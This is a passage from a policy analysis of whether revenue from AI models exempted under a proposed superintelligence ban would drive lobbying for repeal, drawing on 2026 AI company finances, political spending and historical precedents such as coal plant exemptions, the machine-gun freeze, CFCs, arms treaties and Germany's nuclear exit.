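Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented on expensive short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

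OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the previous one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts the full value of its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales (金融界, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026).

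A freeze would remove a large part of these companies' costs. OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, including $19.18 billion for research and development (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) puts the remaining costs at $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, $5.73 billion for sales and marketing, and $1.57 billion for administration. Without research and development spending, OpenAI would have had an operating loss of $1.7 billion instead of about $21 billion.

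Research made up 56% of OpenAI's costs in 2025, down from 63% in 2024, based on figures in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. If the 2025 share held in the third quarter of 2026, dropping all research would have turned that quarter's $10.9 billion loss into a profit of about $0.9 billion. A real freeze would save less, because the company would still pay people to fix safety faults and make the models cheaper to run.

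Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's data note from the research group Epoch AI. Some of that computing serves customers and would continue under a freeze. If half of the spending went to training and research, which is only an assumption, a freeze would have turned the quarter's loss into an operating profit of about $4.4 billion. The first year of a freeze could easily be the most profitable year either company has had.

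### What AI companies spend on politics now

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the watchdog group POGO. POGO counts $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it this year. Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million from clients of all kinds for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

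These sums are small for companies of this size. Anthropic spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter, equal to about 22 minutes of that quarter's revenue. The lobbying focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

The industry spends much more on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterms. These groups include super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and nonprofits that can keep their donors secret.

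The AI industry's largest super PAC network, Leading the Future, has raised over $100 million, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It wants rapid development and lighter regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the immediate aim of the industry's super PACs is to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

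Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit on the other side, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI unless adequate federal safeguards replace the state rules (WYSU, 2026). The head of another campaign group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Anthropic's gift shows that this is an exaggeration. By late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent more than their opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future's network has since moved ahead, with $37.6 million of spending against $23.3 million by Public First's network, according to a tracker run by Citation Needed.

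It is hard to tell what effect this spending has had. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. But both groups may have chosen likely winners. Fortune concluded in June that AI companies were getting very little in return, and Axios noted that their spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters. The cryptocurrency industry is a more worrying example. Its main super PAC spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and the following year Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted.

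None of this spending was aimed mainly at a ban on superintelligence, because no ban has come close to passing. A serious threat of one would presumably prompt far more spending.

### A simple model of spending on repeal

A company should be willing to spend on repeal up to

S = min(Δp × V, C)

where Δp is the increase in the chance of repeal that the money buys, V is how much more the company would be worth without the ban, and C is the cash it can spare.

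OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. Investors are paying 25 times its annualised revenue of about $50 billion because they expect growth. A hypothetical laboratory with $50 billion in revenue might be worth $1.2 trillion without a ban. Under a freeze, investors might value it at eight times its revenue, or $400 billion. After a withdrawal, it might be worth $50 billion for its staff, its equipment and the chance to use its stored weights again.

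The second company in the example earns most of its money from advertising. Its AI business loses $200 billion of value under a freeze and $400 billion under a withdrawal. Suppose either company could raise the chance of repeal by one percentage point.

| | Laboratory, freeze | Laboratory, withdrawal | Advertising company, freeze | Advertising company, withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from repeal (V) | $800bn | $1,150bn | $200bn | $400bn |
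| Worth paying for one point (Δp × V) | $8bn | $11.5bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| Spare cash per year (C) | $10bn | $0.5bn, once reserves are gone | $50bn | $50bn |
| Most it would spend | $8bn | $0.5bn | $2bn | $4bn |

While the laboratory still has reserves, withdrawal raises the two companies' combined maximum from $10 billion to $15.5 billion, because the laboratory has more to gain. Once the reserves run out, withdrawal lowers the maximum to $4.5 billion. Anthropic's $146.6 billion in reserves would cover its current computing bill for more than three and a half years, though part of that sum is a credit line that lenders might cancel.

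The sums in the table are also far larger than anyone now spends on politics. Even with its reserves gone, the laboratory could pay for nearly three times all the election giving that Campaign Legal Center counted. If political spending stays near its present scale, a lack of cash won't limit it, and taking away a company's revenue would mostly make the company more eager for repeal.

Since Gordon Tullock raised the question in 1972, economists have wondered why companies spend so little on politics when so much depends on it. One likely reason is that each extra dollar buys less influence than the last, and conspicuous spending can turn voters against the company. Another is that repealing a ban would help rivals as much as the company that paid for the lobbying, so each company has a reason to let the others pay.

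Recent figures also suggest that lobbying doesn't rise in step with revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, while lobbying by the three companies POGO follows grew by 61%. These figures cover only one year in a young industry, and election giving has grown faster than lobbying.

The case for withdrawal looks better over a longer period. MIRI wants a ban that could last for decades, and a company with steady income can try for repeal every year. If the chance of repeal under a freeze were 1% a year, it would be 18% over twenty years. Suppose that under withdrawal the chance were 2% in each of the first three years, while the laboratories still had reserves, and 0.3% a year after that. The chance over the same twenty years would be 11%.

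But if other companies kept the later figure at 0.8%, the total under withdrawal would also be 18%. All these odds are invented, but they show how much depends on whether the pressure for repeal comes from companies that rely on model revenue or from companies and investors with other income.

### Companies that withdrawal would not defund

Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, compiled the large technology companies' lobbying reports for the second quarter of 2026.

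| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Main source of income | Would withdrawal cut it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6m | Advertising | No |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3m | Advertising | No |
| Microsoft | About $3m | Software and cloud computing | Mostly not |
| Anthropic | $1.97m | Access to its models | Yes |
| Nvidia | $1.25m | AI chips | Partly |
| OpenAI | $1.2m | Access to its models | Yes |

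Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft accounted for about three quarters of the total. They also lobby on privacy, competition law and much else, so the table overstates what they spend on AI. But it does show that they have large lobbying operations, which withdrawing existing models would leave intact. Meta still spent the most of the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

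(POGO's figures imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million. The two groups may treat payments to outside firms differently.)

Election money depends even less on model revenue. Leading the Future's biggest backers include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, with $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with $25 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a tracker of campaign filings. Withdrawing existing models would presumably reduce the value of Brockman's stake in OpenAI, but Andreessen and Horowitz have many other investments. The same tracker showed in June that Meta had put $65 million into two committees that were not yet active.

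Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If Anthropic ran out of cash, its shareholders would still gain from repeal and could pay for a campaign to repeal the ban themselves.

### Why incumbents might defend a freeze

So far the model assumes that developers would want a freeze repealed. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and use it to keep out new competitors. A freeze would do this effectively, because under MIRI's limits a newcomer could not legally train anything on the scale of the established companies' exempt models.

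Bruce Yandle, another economist, added in 1983 that such rules often have two very different groups of supporters. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. Politicians could reward the bootleggers while giving the Baptists' moral reasons in public. With a freeze, safety campaigners would make the moral argument, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could quietly lobby for it.

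The companies would also escape a costly race. Each has to spend billions on research because the others do, and none can safely stop alone. A freeze would stop them all at once, which could make a ban more durable if they came to prefer not having to race.

Some AI company leaders have asked for regulation. In September the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, named Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk as tech leaders at odds with President Trump over his resistance to greater oversight. But oversight is much less restrictive than a ban, and leaders of the same company don't always support the same policy. While Altman was calling for more oversight, OpenAI's Brockman was one of the main donors to a group that wanted less regulation.

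Anthropic's prospectus also contains evidence for both sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A freeze would meet that condition. But he also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A freeze would remove the threat from those rivals, but it would also prevent Anthropic from carrying out the plan.

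In the model, a company defends a freeze only if V is negative, that is, if it would be worth more with the freeze than without it. The laboratory in the example would have to be worth more than $1,200 billion under a freeze. If it were valued at twenty times its yearly profit, it would need to earn over $60 billion a year. Anthropic's profit in the rough calculation above is about $18 billion a year. A laboratory that expected to fall behind its rivals might still prefer a freeze, but the leading laboratories probably would not.

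A middle position would suit the leading companies better. They could defend the rule that keeps newcomers out while lobbying for larger updates to their own models. Legislators who saw the companies publicly supporting the ban might not notice the lobbying until the updates had added up to a much more capable model.

### Price competition and long contracts

Even if a freeze kept out newcomers, the established companies would still compete with each other. None could release a better model to justify a higher price, so they would compete more on price. They have already started to do so. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's recovery partly to "aggressive price cuts", and Anthropic's filing shows that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

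Profits can fall much faster than prices. Suppose a company spends 30 cents to earn each dollar of revenue, which leaves 70 cents for everything else. If competition halves the price and customers use the model as much as before, the company earns 50 cents for the same work and has 20 cents left, so a 50% price cut removes 71% of the margin. Companies that host open-weight models would add to the pressure on prices, since they don't have to recover the cost of training those models.

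Some things would slow this down. Business customers who have built their software around Claude can't switch quickly, and three or four companies selling unchanging products may find it easy to avoid undercutting each other. Cheaper models would also attract more use. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year, according to Landymore. That income depends more on the number of users than on having the best model.

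Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over twenty years, they would cost about $45 billion a year, slightly more than the nearly $40 billion a year Anthropic now spends on computing. But some of the largest contracts are much shorter. Forlini reports deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, lists about $161 billion of five-year leases through the chip company Broadcom. If the SpaceX deals and Broadcom leases ran at the same time, they alone could cost roughly $65 billion a year, nearly all of Anthropic's present revenue.

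Anthropic could pay these bills if it grew fast, but under a freeze it might have to renegotiate them. Courts sometimes release companies from contracts that a new law makes impossible to perform. Anthropic could still use the chips to serve customers, though, so a court might decide that the contracts were unprofitable rather than impossible. SpaceX, Broadcom and Google would then press Anthropic to pay, or ask Congress for relief, which could include lifting the ban.

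I doubt that the leading companies would be content to defend a freeze, at least in its first few years, because they have promised their investors and suppliers growth that a freeze would prevent. But the bills from their supply contracts also make it less likely that a freeze would leave them with much spare cash. Falling prices and contracts this large might prevent the decades of steady profits that supporters of withdrawal tend to assume permitted models would earn.

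### Users and business customers

Companies wouldn't be the only ones lobbying, but Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups with more at stake in total. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. So a person who stands to gain $60 a year will probably leave the work to others, while a company that stands to gain $60 million will hire a lobbyist.

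By this reasoning, most ChatGPT users would complain about a withdrawal but do little to reverse it. Software companies, banks and hospital groups that had built important processes on a frontier model would have much more to lose. They also already have trade associations, so they wouldn't need to organise from scratch. A withdrawal would give them more reason to join the developers' campaign than a freeze would, because a freeze would leave their software working and deny them only future improvements.

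A developer can also show every user a message with a button for contacting their representative, which takes a minute and costs the company almost nothing. In March 2024, TikTok urged its users to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app. So many called that congressional offices struggled to cope, but the committee considering the bill still voted for it 50 to 0. Legislators may see such a campaign as proof that the company has the power they want to limit.

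Olson's argument suggests that the people a ban would protect will be hard to organise, because they include almost everyone. They also can't point to a catastrophe that the ban prevented. Donors and campaign groups partly make up for this. People who live near planned data centres are a more concentrated interest on the same side, and Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having one built in their area. But their objections are mostly about the environment and quality of life, so a freeze that stopped new construction might satisfy them long before it made anyone safe from superintelligence.

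### Remedies

Taxing the profits of permitted models would leave a laboratory less money to spend on seeking repeal, but it can strengthen the motive to seek it if the tax ends with the ban. In the example, the laboratory is worth $400 billion under a freeze and $1,200 billion without one, so it would gain $800 billion from repeal. A 50% profits tax that applied only during the freeze would cut the first figure to $200 billion and raise the gain to $1,000 billion. The laboratory would have less cash, but cash probably isn't what limits its spending on repeal. If the tax continued after repeal, both values would halve and the gain would fall to $400 billion. The tax should therefore be in a separate law, so that repealing the ban doesn't end it.

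Sanders has proposed taking shares instead of profits. In June 2026 he introduced a bill for a sovereign wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Keep the Future Human suggests a similar fund that would pay dividends to the population. If such a fund held 20% of the laboratory in the example, private owners would gain $640 billion from repeal instead of $800 billion. But the fund would gain the other $160 billion, about $470 for each American, which would give voters a financial reason to support repeal. The fund could avoid this by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of other investments.

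A government could go further and place the weights of permitted models with a public body, which would pay companies a fixed fee to run them. The fee would be those companies' only revenue from the models, and inspectors could more easily check that nobody had retrained the models. Developers would still want the right to build new models, though, and might be owed compensation for the old ones. Public custody would also give one government a great deal of power over a technology that many people rely on, and give thieves a single target.

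Limits on political spending would address the problem more directly, but in the United States the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision is an obstacle. Campaign Legal Center wants that legal framework overturned and, until then, better disclosure and stricter enforcement of the rule against outside groups coordinating with candidates. Better disclosure is the more realistic of these, but it would not limit the influence it reveals.

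Legislators should also expect companies to seek changes short of repeal. Raising MIRI's limit on retraining from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP would sound like a technical correction, and cutting the inspectors' budget might not make the news. Few voters would notice such changes, so a company could probably spend much less to win them than to win repeal. The law could make them harder to win by requiring a recorded vote to raise any limit and immediate publication of every exception.

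### What evidence would decide the matter

Share prices could show whether companies gain or lose from a freeze. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. If its shares rose relative to the market on a day when a freeze became more likely, that would suggest investors expected the company to profit from the ban, as Stigler's theory implies. If the shares fell sharply, Anthropic would have a strong reason to seek repeal. Economists could run the same test for Alphabet and Meta, whose shares already trade, although AI is a smaller part of their value.

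Lobbying reports would provide only limited evidence of whether revenue from permitted models would erode a ban. American companies have to name the bills they lobby on, but they don't have to give their position or say how much they spent on each. Still, if the Sanders-Casar bill began to advance, a sudden rise in lobbying spending by companies that named it would be informative. Comparing companies that depend on selling access to models with those that have other income would be more informative.

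If each company reported separately what it spends on serving existing models, its accounts would show how much profit a freeze would leave. The prices of older models after rivals have caught up would show how quickly competition reduces that profit. Developers' long-term computing contracts also matter, especially any clauses that let a developer cancel if the law forbids further training.

This evidence is indirect, because no government has yet frozen frontier AI. But governments have banned other products while letting existing stock stay in use, and the actions of those products' makers afterward are a more direct test of whether an exemption erodes a ban.

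## What earlier bans did with existing stock

Governments have had to decide what to do about existing coal plants, guns, refrigerators, battleships, missiles and nuclear reactors. These cases show how owners behaved after a law spared what they had, and which exemptions people found easiest to stretch. But none of these things is much like a language model, and there are too few cases to estimate odds reliably.

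### Coal plants under the US Clean Air Act

In 1977 Congress created New Source Review, a permit system that in practice required new large coal-fired boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Boilers already in service were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them. The exemption could save the owner of a 100-megawatt boiler $25–150 million in installation costs and up to $2 million a year in running costs, according to official estimates in *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022).

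Congress did not expect the exemption to matter for long. Legislators assumed a plant lasted about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker thought most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

Some of these boilers would have lasted that long anyway. To isolate the effect of the exemption, Bialek and colleagues compared exempt boilers with regulated ones, allowing for differences in the boilers and in other pollution rules. The exemption raised a boiler's chance of surviving another year by 1.5 percentage points, and exempt boilers ran for about 800 more hours a year. Over thirty years, cutting the annual closure rate from 3% to 1.5%, for example, would raise the share of boilers left from about 40% to about 64%.

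Exempt boilers also stayed dirtier. In 1998, the worst year, the older boilers in the study emitted 5.2 million short tons of sulphur dioxide, and Bialek and colleagues estimate that 1.6 million of those tons were due to the exemption. By their own back-of-the-envelope estimate, the damage was $65 billion. The effect was smaller in states with strict rules of their own.

The owners benefited from not having to buy scrubbers and from a law that made it expensive for anyone to build a competing plant. They defended the exemption mainly by arguing about what counted as a modification. A plant could keep its exemption if it did only routine maintenance, and over the years owners replaced major parts and called that maintenance. The Justice Department eventually challenged this practice, filing seven lawsuits against utilities on November 3, 1999 (Congressional Research Service, *Air Quality and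 Electricity*, 2000). The suits covered 17 coal plants, and officials were looking at about 120 in all (Project Finance, *Older Power Plants Under Siege For Air Emissions*).

One of the companies, American Electric Power, settled in 2007 and agreed to spend about $4.6 billion on pollution controls. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to let owners replace equipment worth up to 20% of a unit's value without losing the exemption, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006. Duke Energy succeeded for a while in arguing that a change should count as a modification only if it raised a plant's hourly emissions, but it lost in the Supreme Court in 2007, thirty years after the law passed.

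Coal plants are also still getting relief from newer rules. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the exemptions, power plants have received two-year exemptions from the stricter 2024 mercury standards, and the exemptions now run until July 2029. Two years is the longest the Clean Air Act allows.

The developer of an exempt AI model could also describe an upgrade as maintenance, and this would be harder to detect. Rebuilding a boiler takes weeks and leaves invoices and witnesses, while a company with enough chips can retrain a model in an afternoon without changing how much storage its weights take up.

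### Machine guns in the United States

Congress froze the civilian stock of machine guns in 1986. The law forbids anyone to transfer or possess one, with exceptions for governments and for guns lawfully possessed before May 19 of that year, according to *Transferring Machine Guns Between Qualified Licensees* (2026) by ATF, the federal firearms regulator. Owners of the older guns can keep them or, with ATF's approval, sell them.

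In February 2016 ATF counted 175,977 of these transferable guns, according to Folloder, who writes for an association of machine-gun dealers and collectors. The figure has a margin of error because the registry's records date back more than eighty years. The same count included 297,667 guns registered since the freeze, which only governments and licensed businesses may have. The exemption for official business had let in about 120,000 more guns than the frozen stock contained.

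Prices of the transferable guns rose enormously. The table combines figures from *This Machine Gun Merchant Sold Hundreds of Fully Automatic Weapons Last Year* (Davies, 2018) and Firearms News' *How to Find Investment-Grade Guns*.

| Gun | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| M16 receiver (the registered part of the rifle) | $600 in 1987 | Nearly $30,000 recently | About 50 times |
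| Thompson M1 | About $9,000 in 2004 | Almost $27,000 in 2017 | 3 times |
| Heckler & Koch MP5 | Almost $12,000 in 2003 | $42,000 in 2017 | 3.5 times |

After inflation, the price of the M16 receiver still rose about nineteenfold, although its owner thinks the metal is worth about $75. The freeze doesn't explain all of this increase. Ianamico, who writes for the magazine *Small Arms Review*, recalls that prices doubled overnight after the ban but then rose only modestly for years. He attributes the later increase mainly to the internet, where many more people learned that they could legally own a machine gun. Prices rose because supply could not grow to meet the new demand.

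Owners profit from the freeze, but their organisations oppose it. Folloder (2017) wrote that his association would gladly support repeal, and denied that a "good old boys club" was protecting the value of its collections. He expected only a modest fall in the price of some common guns. Gun Owners of America, a lobbying group, says it has fought the freeze since 1986. Even so, the first bill for full repeal came only in May 2026, according to *Congressman Patronis Introduces the "Firearm Freedom Act"* (Office of Congressman Jimmy Patronis, 2026).

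The delay could mean that repeal seemed hopeless, or that few owners cared enough to press for it. An owner who privately likes the freeze has no need to defend it while repeal is a distant prospect. Shea, another writer in the trade, told collectors that the "status quo is what keeps the prices going up", and that a change in the law could lower them. Owners have publicly opposed the freeze, but that is weak evidence of what the wealthiest of them want.

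The freeze has worked fairly well for the guns it covers. Registered machine guns are so rare in crime that ATF's main tables of traced guns have no category for them, according to a letter from seventeen state attorneys general, *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). But a small illegal part, called a conversion device, can make an ordinary semi-automatic gun fire continuously. Officials recovered and traced 658 suspected conversion devices in 2019 and 5,816 in 2023. Most illegal machine guns have come from cheap changes to legal guns, and very few from the registered stock.

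Manufacturers and dealers may also soon find the official exemption easier to use. ATF has proposed letting dealers obtain several guns of one model for police demonstrations without showing why they want more than one. The State Attorneys General oppose another proposal, which would let military contractors register and sell leftover weapons without case-by-case approval. The freeze has also been challenged in court, and in November 2026 a federal appeals court declined by a single vote to rehear the challenge, according to *A Single Vote Keeps a Major Challenge to the Machine Gun Ban on Ice* (Edwards, 2026).

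Freezing an AI model would fix its design but, unlike a freeze on existing guns, would not limit the number of copies. The owner of an exempt model can serve another hundred million customers by adding chips, whereas a gun collector can sell a rifle only once. Scarcity therefore would not make access expensive, and the profit would go to a few developers instead of thousands of collectors.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

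Manufacturers used CFCs, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. The 1987 Montreal treaty called for a freeze at 1986 levels, a 20% cut by mid-1994 and another 30% cut by mid-1999 (Los Angeles Times, *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*). Governments later tightened the timetable, and rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

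The Montreal Protocol limited the production and trade of CFCs but let people keep using what they had. A family could keep its old refrigerator until it broke, and a garage could refill a car's air conditioner with recycled or stockpiled CFCs. Manufacturers had wanted this. Their main concern, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), was to coordinate the change with new products without making existing equipment obsolete.

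Countries could ask permission to make more after the deadline for a few essential uses. A use was essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society depended on it and it had no feasible alternative. Governments requested a quantity for a given year, technical experts reviewed the request, and the treaty's members voted on it. Asthma inhalers were the main example. American patients could still buy a few CFC inhalers until the end of 2013, long after the general ban. The quantities were small and shrank as companies developed replacements.

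A similar exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was much looser at first. When the ban took effect in rich countries in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its former use. The exempted amount took more than a decade to fall close to zero. Farmers had a weaker case than asthma patients but a strong lobby, and the test for their exemption gave more weight to economic losses.

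DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, opposed controls for most of this period. It had promised in 1975 to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat to health, but also warned of heavy economic costs and lobbied for delay. In the early 1980s it stopped funding its research into substitutes because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained available.

In September 1986 DuPont changed course and came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole the year before had made strict American rules look likely, and the company's own scientists had concluded that growing production would damage the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit mattered too. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. Nobody would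 buy the substitutes unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to a national law, because US producers had lost about a fifth of the world market through an earlier American ban on CFC spray cans.

DuPont committed to phasing out CFCs before it had substitutes ready, contrary to what people often say. It announced the phase-out in March 1988, according to INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), when substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away (Los Angeles Times, *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). One promising solvent had just turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont introduced its first new refrigerants in 1991 and was making eight blends by the end of 1994 (ACHR News, *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*). It had supported the treaty several years before it had much to sell, when it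 expected to win the market for substitutes.

DuPont had not fully changed its position in 1986. *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, says DuPont campaigned against effective controls even after the treaty was signed. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, compared with the EPA's ten.

The ban on CFCs held better than most, although people smuggled them in the 1990s to service old equipment. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for years, even though almost no one acknowledged making it. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air from thousands of kilometres away, but there is no comparable way to detect a hidden copy of a model.

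The Montreal Protocol is also a poor guide to how AI developers would behave. It stopped an old product and opened a market for a new one, whereas a ban on superintelligence that exempted existing models would stop the new product and leave companies selling the old one. To be in DuPont's position, a developer would need a profitable product that the ban allowed and that customers bought only because of the ban. Specialised AI for medicine or engineering might be such a product, but the leading laboratories have built their businesses around general models.

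### Battleships in 1922 and missiles in 1972

The Washington Naval Treaty made navies destroy existing ships and stop building battleships for ten years. The United States could keep 18 of its largest warships, Britain 22 and Japan 10, and each had to scrap or sink most of the rest. The treaty set deadlines and defined what counted as scrapping. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which was about three quarters complete.

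The United States wanted to scrap the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*, which it considered unfinished. Japan insisted that the ship was already in service, and Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for it. The negotiators let Japan keep it. In return, the United States completed two battleships that it had planned to scrap, and Britain built two new ones. All three countries gave up older ships in exchange, so the total did not rise, but they ended up with five modern battleships that the original plan had ruled out. Developers with half-trained models would have just as much reason to argue over what counts as "existing".

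Navies then put their money into ships that the treaty restricted less. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and limited the size of its guns, but not the number of cruisers, so the leading navies built dozens close to the limit. The United States and Japan also turned unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed and which became more important than battleships. Japan and Italy also cheated by building cruisers well over 10,000 tons and understating their weight. A treaty signed in London in 1930 capped the size of cruiser fleets too, but in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936, nearly fifteen years after the signing.

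SALT I, the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let both sides keep their existing missiles. Its five-year interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side had built or was building, which was 1,054 for the Americans and about 1,600 for the Soviets. It also capped missiles on submarines. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, so neither had to let in inspectors.

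The freeze covered launchers but not warheads. Between 1970 and 1975, the US Air Force replaced 550 missiles that carried one warhead each with Minuteman IIIs that carried three. The number of launchers stayed at 1,054, but the number of warheads on them went from 1,054 to

550 × 3 + 504 × 1 = 2,154.

The Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles a few years later. Neither side broke the agreement by doing this, and both had expected it, since the Americans began deploying the new missile two years before the signing.

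SALT I expired in October 1977, but both countries said they would keep to its limits. They then broadly observed its successor, SALT II, which the US Senate never approved. In 1986 President Reagan abandoned the limits of both agreements. The restraint on launchers lasted about fourteen years, almost as long as the Washington Treaty, although SALT I was formally in force for only five.

Destroying ships delayed an arms buildup more than freezing missile launchers did. Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship about twice the size the treaty had allowed, in 1937, and it did not enter service until December 1941. The superpowers' arsenals grew throughout the freeze. This is partly because a navy can't quickly replace a battleship, while an air force can fit a better missile into an existing silo. Frozen AI models are more like the silos, because customers can get more out of them without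 changing the weights.

### German nuclear power

In 2002 Germany's Social Democratic and Green government banned new commercial reactors and gave each existing one an allowance of electricity it could still generate. The allowances totaled about 2,620 terawatt-hours, roughly enough for each reactor to reach 32 years of operation. Operators could transfer allowances from older reactors to newer ones. They had agreed to this in 2000 in exchange for a promise that the government would not otherwise interfere with their plants.

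Limiting a reactor's total output has a weakness, because operators can keep the reactor open longer by running it less. As some old reactors approached their limits, critics accused their operators of running them slowly to keep them open until a friendlier government took office. Angela Merkel formed a friendlier coalition in 2009. The next year, the heads of the big power companies and other executives called for longer operation in newspaper advertisements, and the coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. In return, it introduced a tax on nuclear fuel.

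The extension lasted only a few months. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel's government ordered the oldest reactors offline. By August a new law had closed eight permanently and given the other nine fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022. The operators sued. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the exit, but held that the state owed the operators compensation for some of the electricity the 2002 deal had allowed them to generate and for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. After another lawsuit, the two sides settled in March 2021.

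| Operator | Compensation |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |
| Total | About €2.43 billion |

Most of this paid for the lost electricity, and only a small part for investments made after the extension. The Swedish state company Vattenfall also dropped a claim for several billion euros before an international tribunal. After the Constitutional Court struck down the fuel tax in 2017, the state had to refund about €6.3 billion of it, plus interest. This refund, which was separate from the compensation for the exit, cost the government most of what it had gained from the 2010 bargain.

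Germany completed its nuclear exit after one more delay. During the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government let the last three reactors run until April 15, 2023, three and a half months past the deadline. Critics of the exit wanted a much longer extension because they thought Germany was giving up low-carbon electricity when it needed it most.

Germany paid partly because it had promised specific quantities and then taken some back. A legislator who exempts AI models could avoid such a promise by stating that permission may end at any time, and American law would probably be less generous to the owners anyway. Closing a reactor is also simpler in practice than withdrawing an AI model. Everyone can see whether the reactor is running, the operator has to remove the fuel, and nobody can restart it from a copy in another country.

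### Which features mattered

The table compares the cases on four points that could affect an exemption for AI models.

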